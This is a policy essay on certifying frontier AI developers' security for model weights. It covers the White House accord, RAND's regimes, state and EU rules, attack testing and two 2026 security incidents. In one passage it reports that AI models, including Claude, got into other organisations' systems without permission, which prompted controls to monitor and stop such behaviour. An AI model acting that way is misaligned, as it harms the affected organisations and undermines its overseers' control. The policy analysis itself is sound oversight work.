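They also thought Chakrabarti and Strauss had been too pessimistic, because an attacker who tests the system may learn that he is marked for close screening and give up. In their example, basic screening catches 20% of attackers and close screening catches 85%. The system has a 60% chance of marking a lone attacker for close screening, and he will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. If he doesn't test the system, he estimates his chance at 41% and attacks. If he tests it first, there is a 60% chance that he finds he is marked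 and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success, so his overall chance falls to 32%.

An employee who notices how closely the company watches its weights may decide that a theft isn't worth the risk of prison. But a foreign hacking group risks much less from a failed attempt, and it can try again or move on to another developer.

Both papers favour improving the basic checks that apply to everyone. For model weights, that would mean strong minimum protection wherever a copy exists.

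### Known security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents at frontier developers became public in October 2026. In neither case did the company find that anyone had reached its weights.

On 9 October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with secretly installing a recorder to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026) cites the criminal complaint as saying that OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the complaint, the engineer joined in July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings there.

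The arrested OpenAI employee pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November, and the law presumes him innocent unless convicted. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

If the charge is true, the recorder put OpenAI's know-how at risk, which a certificate of weight security would not cover. An employee would also have turned against the company within about 14 months of joining, and a background check at hiring can't rule that out.

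In the other incident, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages.

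Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules that Anthropic's bug-bounty programme sets for outsiders who look for flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

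The two accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ on how serious the intrusion was. An intrusion that stops at business systems doesn't test the defences around the weights, so it is poor evidence of whether a thief could have taken them. This one does show that outsiders could quickly get at real internal data. Staff records could help someone recruit an insider, which is one reason a weight-security audit shouldn't ignore the systems that hold them.

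Both cases also bear on d, the chance that outsiders would learn of a theft. The public heard about the recorder after a criminal charge, and about the intrusion after the intruder announced it. A thief who copied the weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might too, so it would be unwise to assume that d is close to 100%.

### What attack tests measure

In an authorised attack test, specialists try to break in with the owner's permission. This measures security more directly than a document review does. If a policy says two people must approve any copying of the weights, a tester can find out whether the system lets one person do it alone. A test also covers how staff, software and procedures work together, so it can reveal gaps between controls that each look adequate on paper.

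Tests of border and airport security have exposed failures of this kind. Bakshi and Gans note that ABC News journalists twice shipped nuclear material into the United States in cargo containers, and that GAO investigators twice brought radioactive material in through inland borders. Martonosi and Barnett cite undercover tests in 2003 in which screeners at 15 airports repeatedly missed weapons and explosives. All these places had procedures meant to catch such items, and an auditor reviewing the paperwork might well have approved those procedures.

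A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, but how much a failed one shows depends on how good the testers were. Suppose half of all developers are secure, and a team of testers would get into 60% of the insecure ones. If the team fails to get into a particular developer, the chance that the developer is secure rises from 50% to 71%. If the team would get into 90% of insecure developers, the chance rises to 91%. Anyone relying on a test therefore needs to know how skilled the testers were, how long they had and what the developer allowed them to try.

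Testers could also estimate how likely a developer is to notice a theft by staging 20 thefts of a dummy file and counting how many the company detects. If it detected 15, its estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. If all six companies in the earlier example had a 75% detection rate and reported every theft they noticed, the upper limit on the yearly theft rate would be about 13%. Across the confidence interval for the detection rate, that limit would range from 11% to 20%. These figures would apply only to thieves as easy to notice as the testers, and the most skilled thieves are probably harder to notice.

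Authorised testers can't blackmail an employee, attack a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part, or spend three years getting someone hired. The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral is partly about such limits. A company has good reasons to set limits, since a careless test can expose customers' data, but a thief will ignore those limits. A company can therefore get an impressive pass on a narrow test in which nobody tried the route a thief is most likely to take.

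Testers may also think too much like the people who designed the system. The Secure 1000, an airport body scanner, had been evaluated in secret, according to UC San Diego. University researchers bought a surplus machine and found blind spots that an attacker who studied it could have exploited. One of them, Hovav Shacham, argued for "rigorous, public, independent testing". AI developers couldn't safely publish every weakness, but an overseer could bring in several independent teams and publish how many got in.

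A test result also goes out of date quickly. A developer that keeps out a good team of testers in March may connect a new supplier to its systems in April, and the March test won't have covered that connection.

Document review is still useful because testers who find one way in have little reason to look for the rest. For example, a test might show that one former contractor's account still has access to the weights, and a reviewer with the full list of accounts could then find 40 more former contractors' accounts with the same access.

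## Certification schemes proposed for AI developers

Six American companies have agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord has several of the steps of a certification scheme, including an outside audit, but nobody issues a certificate.

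### The White House accord

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the text closely. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
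2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord names no enforcer or penalty. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

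Neither Webindia123 nor Mascellino mentions a promise to protect model weights from theft. The accord responds to cases of AI models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic had reported four such cases involving its Claude models, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Some of the accord's controls could still help protect weights, because software that detects a model reaching an outside system might also detect an employee sending data there. But an auditor could do everything the accord calls for without finding out how many people can copy the weights.

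The company also chooses its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. The signatories say the audits will give the public confidence in their technology, but that claim is hard to justify if the public never sees the results.

### The deadlines for December and January

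The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

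As of 6 December, the auditors had no deadline for finishing. The pledges were still voluntary, and the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to cover were undefined, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

Another problem is that companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards, so an auditor may start work with nothing agreed to check against. The auditor could help the company write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. If each company sets its own internal standards, a pass at one may also mean much less than a pass at another. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually solve this.

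The task force has a broader job than the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. This could matter more for weight security than the audits, because a theft of weights is a breach. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

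### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve developers' security, of which the industry-led certificate is only one.

**Government-enforced standards** would aim to keep out foreign states. They would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register them, assess themselves and submit a security plan. The institute would sort them by risk, approve the plans and inspect the sites. Its own specialists would try to break in, and developers would send it quarterly risk reports.

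**Authorisation for federal use** would apply only to developers that want to sell to the government. It would extend FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services. Requirements would be stricter for more sensitive data, and an outside assessor would check that developers meet them.

**Industry-led certification** would leave the standards to a consortium, which would keep a public registry and could remove a developer from it.

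**Self-regulation with government help** would not require developers to meet a common standard. Officials would share intelligence about attackers, help develop voluntary standards, and give developers more access to government penetration testers and to programmes that vet staff.

The table gives RAND's ratings. RAND scored how well each approach minimises the burden on industry, so the last column reverses those scores.

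| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings can't show which approach protects best, because the industries RAND studied face different attackers and their records are hard to compare. The high rating for government standards also holds only if the regulator uses its powers, which customs often failed to do with CTPAT.

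The rating for federal authorisation depends on how much a developer wants the government's business. If federal contracts brought in 2% of its revenue, giving them up would lose it at most that much, which may be less than the cost of meeting a strict standard. Developers would have more reason to seek authorisation if banks and hospitals also bought only from authorised developers.

On this scale, the accord is self-regulation with an auditor. It is not an industry-led certificate because it has no common standard, public registry or threat of removal.

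### Security duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure those models, including their weights, and the buildings and machines that hold them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply.

A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. Whether it also covers foreign intelligence services depends on which threats the developer expects. The code also lists controls, including a register of every device and location that stores the weights, but developers can substitute others that achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download,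 which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

If a developer learns that someone has taken its weights, it has five days to make a first report to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Signing benefits a developer because the Commission then checks whether it follows the code instead of asking it to prove compliance some other way.

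The code comes closer than the accord to a usable certificate because it makes a developer state what kind of attacker its security is meant to stop. But the developer sets that goal itself and, in most cases, chooses who tests whether it has been met. The AI Office can see the full security plan, while customers may see only a summary.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection and does not require an outside audit. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer violates its own framework. This makes the framework stronger than an ordinary self-attestation, but it also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

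The California law has a bigger gap on theft. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule, even if it knew the same day.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred. It sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These fines are small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model, so the threat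 of bad publicity probably matters more.

### Assurance levels and licensed verifiers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which the nonprofit AVERI published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that rank audits by how thorough they are. At the lowest, AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

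A certificate needs both a RAND security level and an assurance level (AAL). A security level such as SL3 describes the attacker that a system can probably stop, while an AAL describes how much work the auditor did to find out. "SL3, checked at AAL-1" might mean that an auditor spent a few weeks on systems the developer had agreed to show. The same claim checked at AAL-4 would be much stronger evidence, because the developer would have had far less chance to hide a weakness. However, AALs rank audits by their design and don't show how reliable each kind is.

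AVERI's levels don't specify who should do the auditing. Fathom, another nonprofit, promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to set detailed standards and certify developers. In 2025 California considered a version of this, Senate Bill 813, which would have let the state designate private regulators. The bill's early text gave a certified developer a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year.

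Competition between verifiers could produce better tests faster than a government agency would. But if a certificate gives legal protection, it is most valuable to the developers most likely to cause harm, and they would have good reason to look for the most lenient verifier. It would be safer to give weaker protection, where a court could treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took reasonable care but let the other side show that the audit was poor or that the developer changed its systems afterwards.

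### Trusted status for data centres

Export control offers the closest parallel to a trusted-trader programme. In October 2024 the US Commerce Department opened its validated end-user programme to data centres abroad. Exporters of advanced AI chips may normally need a licence for each sale, but approved data centres can receive chips without separate licences. Officials from several departments first vet a data centre's security, customers and ownership, and the operator has to accept on-site reviews by American officials.

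A January 2025 rule would have expanded this status, attached detailed security conditions to it, and imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The original idea of certifying data centres is still a good one for model weights, because developers run copies of their models in data centres that other companies own. Data centres have to queue for chips, so officials can offer them an incentive that they can't offer a developer seeking a place in a registry. Officials could make weight security a condition of the status and have testers attempt attacks before the first shipment. Once the chips arrive, withdrawing the status would affect only future shipments, so the testers would need to return.

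### The schemes compared

The table compares the main designs. The entries for RAND's three regimes are based on the report's summary, and a dash means the summary or proposal does not settle the point.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who picks and pays the auditor | Surprise checks | Attack tests | Incident reports | Penalty | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | The company | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Separate federal system planned | None | No formal relief |
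| RAND: government standards | New federal institute | Government inspects | — | By government testers | Yes, plus quarterly risk reports | Graduated penalties, suspension | Nothing extra; compulsory |
| RAND: federal use | Federal agencies | Outside assessor; payer open | — | Vulnerability scans | Yes | Loss of authorisation | Federal sales |
| RAND: industry certificate | Industry consortium | Outside auditor; payer open | — | Vulnerability scans | Yes | Public decertification | Place in a registry |
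| EU code of practice | Code written by experts; developer sets its own security goal | The developer | None in the code | Arranged by the developer | Five days for stolen weights | Fines under the AI Act | Simpler proof of compliance |
| California law | The developer, in its framework | No audit required | None | None required | 15 days, if theft causes death or injury | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
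| New York law | The developer, in its protocol | No audit required | None | None required | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Licensed verifiers | The verifier, under state supervision | Usually the developer | — | — | — | Loss of certificate | Some protection in lawsuits |
| Data-centre export status | Commerce Department | Government reviews | — | — | Regular reports to government | Loss of status | Chips without separate licences |

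No scheme in the table clearly includes surprise checks, although results from Indian drug factories suggest they are among the most useful things an overseer can do. Only RAND's government regime uses attack testers from outside the developer. It is also the only one that would need Congress to create a new regulator, which makes it the hardest to set up.

The accord's lack of formal relief is an advantage, because companies do not get fewer tests in return for signing. But signing a promise that nobody can enforce may help them avoid binding rules, which would be more valuable to them than fewer tests. Basu described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI safety failures.

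### The case for certifying now

Timing is a good argument for certifying now. The companies are about to sign contracts with auditors, and the terms they agree this winter may become standard. Adding weight security to those contracts would cost much less than creating a new scheme later. Each contract could specify which attackers the company means to stop, list every site that holds the weights and set a deadline for the audit. It could also require the auditor to send its findings to the task force and the board at the same time.

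Waiting also won't reveal how often insecure developers would pass, because only audits of real companies can supply that evidence. Early audits would train people who could later work for a regulator. They may also lead to security fixes, as the health-care and payment-card checks did.

An early standard may be poor and hard to change. CTPAT, the US supply-chain security program, took years to recover from a hasty start. A government could avoid the worst of these problems by running the first two years as a trial, in which developers would undergo full audits and fix the flaws found but receive no public certificate or relief. It could then publish how many deliberately planted flaws the auditors found before deciding whether to reward developers that pass.

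I think this is the best use of the accord's auditors. The companies would have to consent, and a company that expected to do badly might refuse.

### The case for waiting or choosing another tool

The strongest reason to hold back on certification is that a weak certificate could replace something better. Officials are under pressure to show that someone is in control. In a September poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Certifying developers would relieve some of that pressure whether or not their weights were safe. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and specialists still disagree about which controls would stop a state hacking group. A shortage of assessors held back the Pentagon's scheme too, though certifying AI developers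 would require far fewer of them.

Liability would avoid the argument about standards, because a developer that had to pay for the harm done with its stolen weights could decide for itself which defences to buy. But a developer that expected to pay for only part of the harm would spend too little on security, even if it calculated its risks perfectly. Suppose a theft causes $500 billion of damage, there is a one in ten chance that a court traces the harm to the developer, and the developer can pay no more than $200 billion. Its expected payment is $20 billion, or 4% of the damage. Liability works better for harms that are smaller and easier to trace, such as a leak of customers' data.

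A mandatory licence would apply even to developers that refuse to join a voluntary scheme. The government could forbid a company to train or release a model above some level of capability until the company had passed a security test. Licensing would still require good inspections, as China's rush to certify its drug factories showed. It could also entrench the largest developers, since smaller rivals may not be able to afford the same security.

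Direct government inspection could help most against the most dangerous thieves. Government testers would not depend on developers for fees, and they could use secret information about how foreign intelligence services break in. They might not need to wait for Congress, because under RAND's fourth approach, developers would invite them in. Private auditors could continue to check accounts, logs and repairs, which depends less on secret information.

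The American government already has some direct access to new models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarks of what models can do, according to a summary of it, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. These measures help officials judge how much a theft would matter, but they don't test whether a thief could get the weights.

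Government inspectors would have conflicts of interest too. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reported. The donation gives outsiders a reason to want to see the inspectors' results, though it does not show that officials will go easy on the company. Trump has said he may set up a ten-person board to police AI safety. Its independence would depend on who appoints the members and whether the president can dismiss them over a harsh report.

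Secrecy would make such conflicts harder to detect. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing frontier models and argued that such reviews need public oversight. Inspectors could keep any weaknesses secret and still publish which developers they tested, what class of attacker they imitated and whether they reached the weights.
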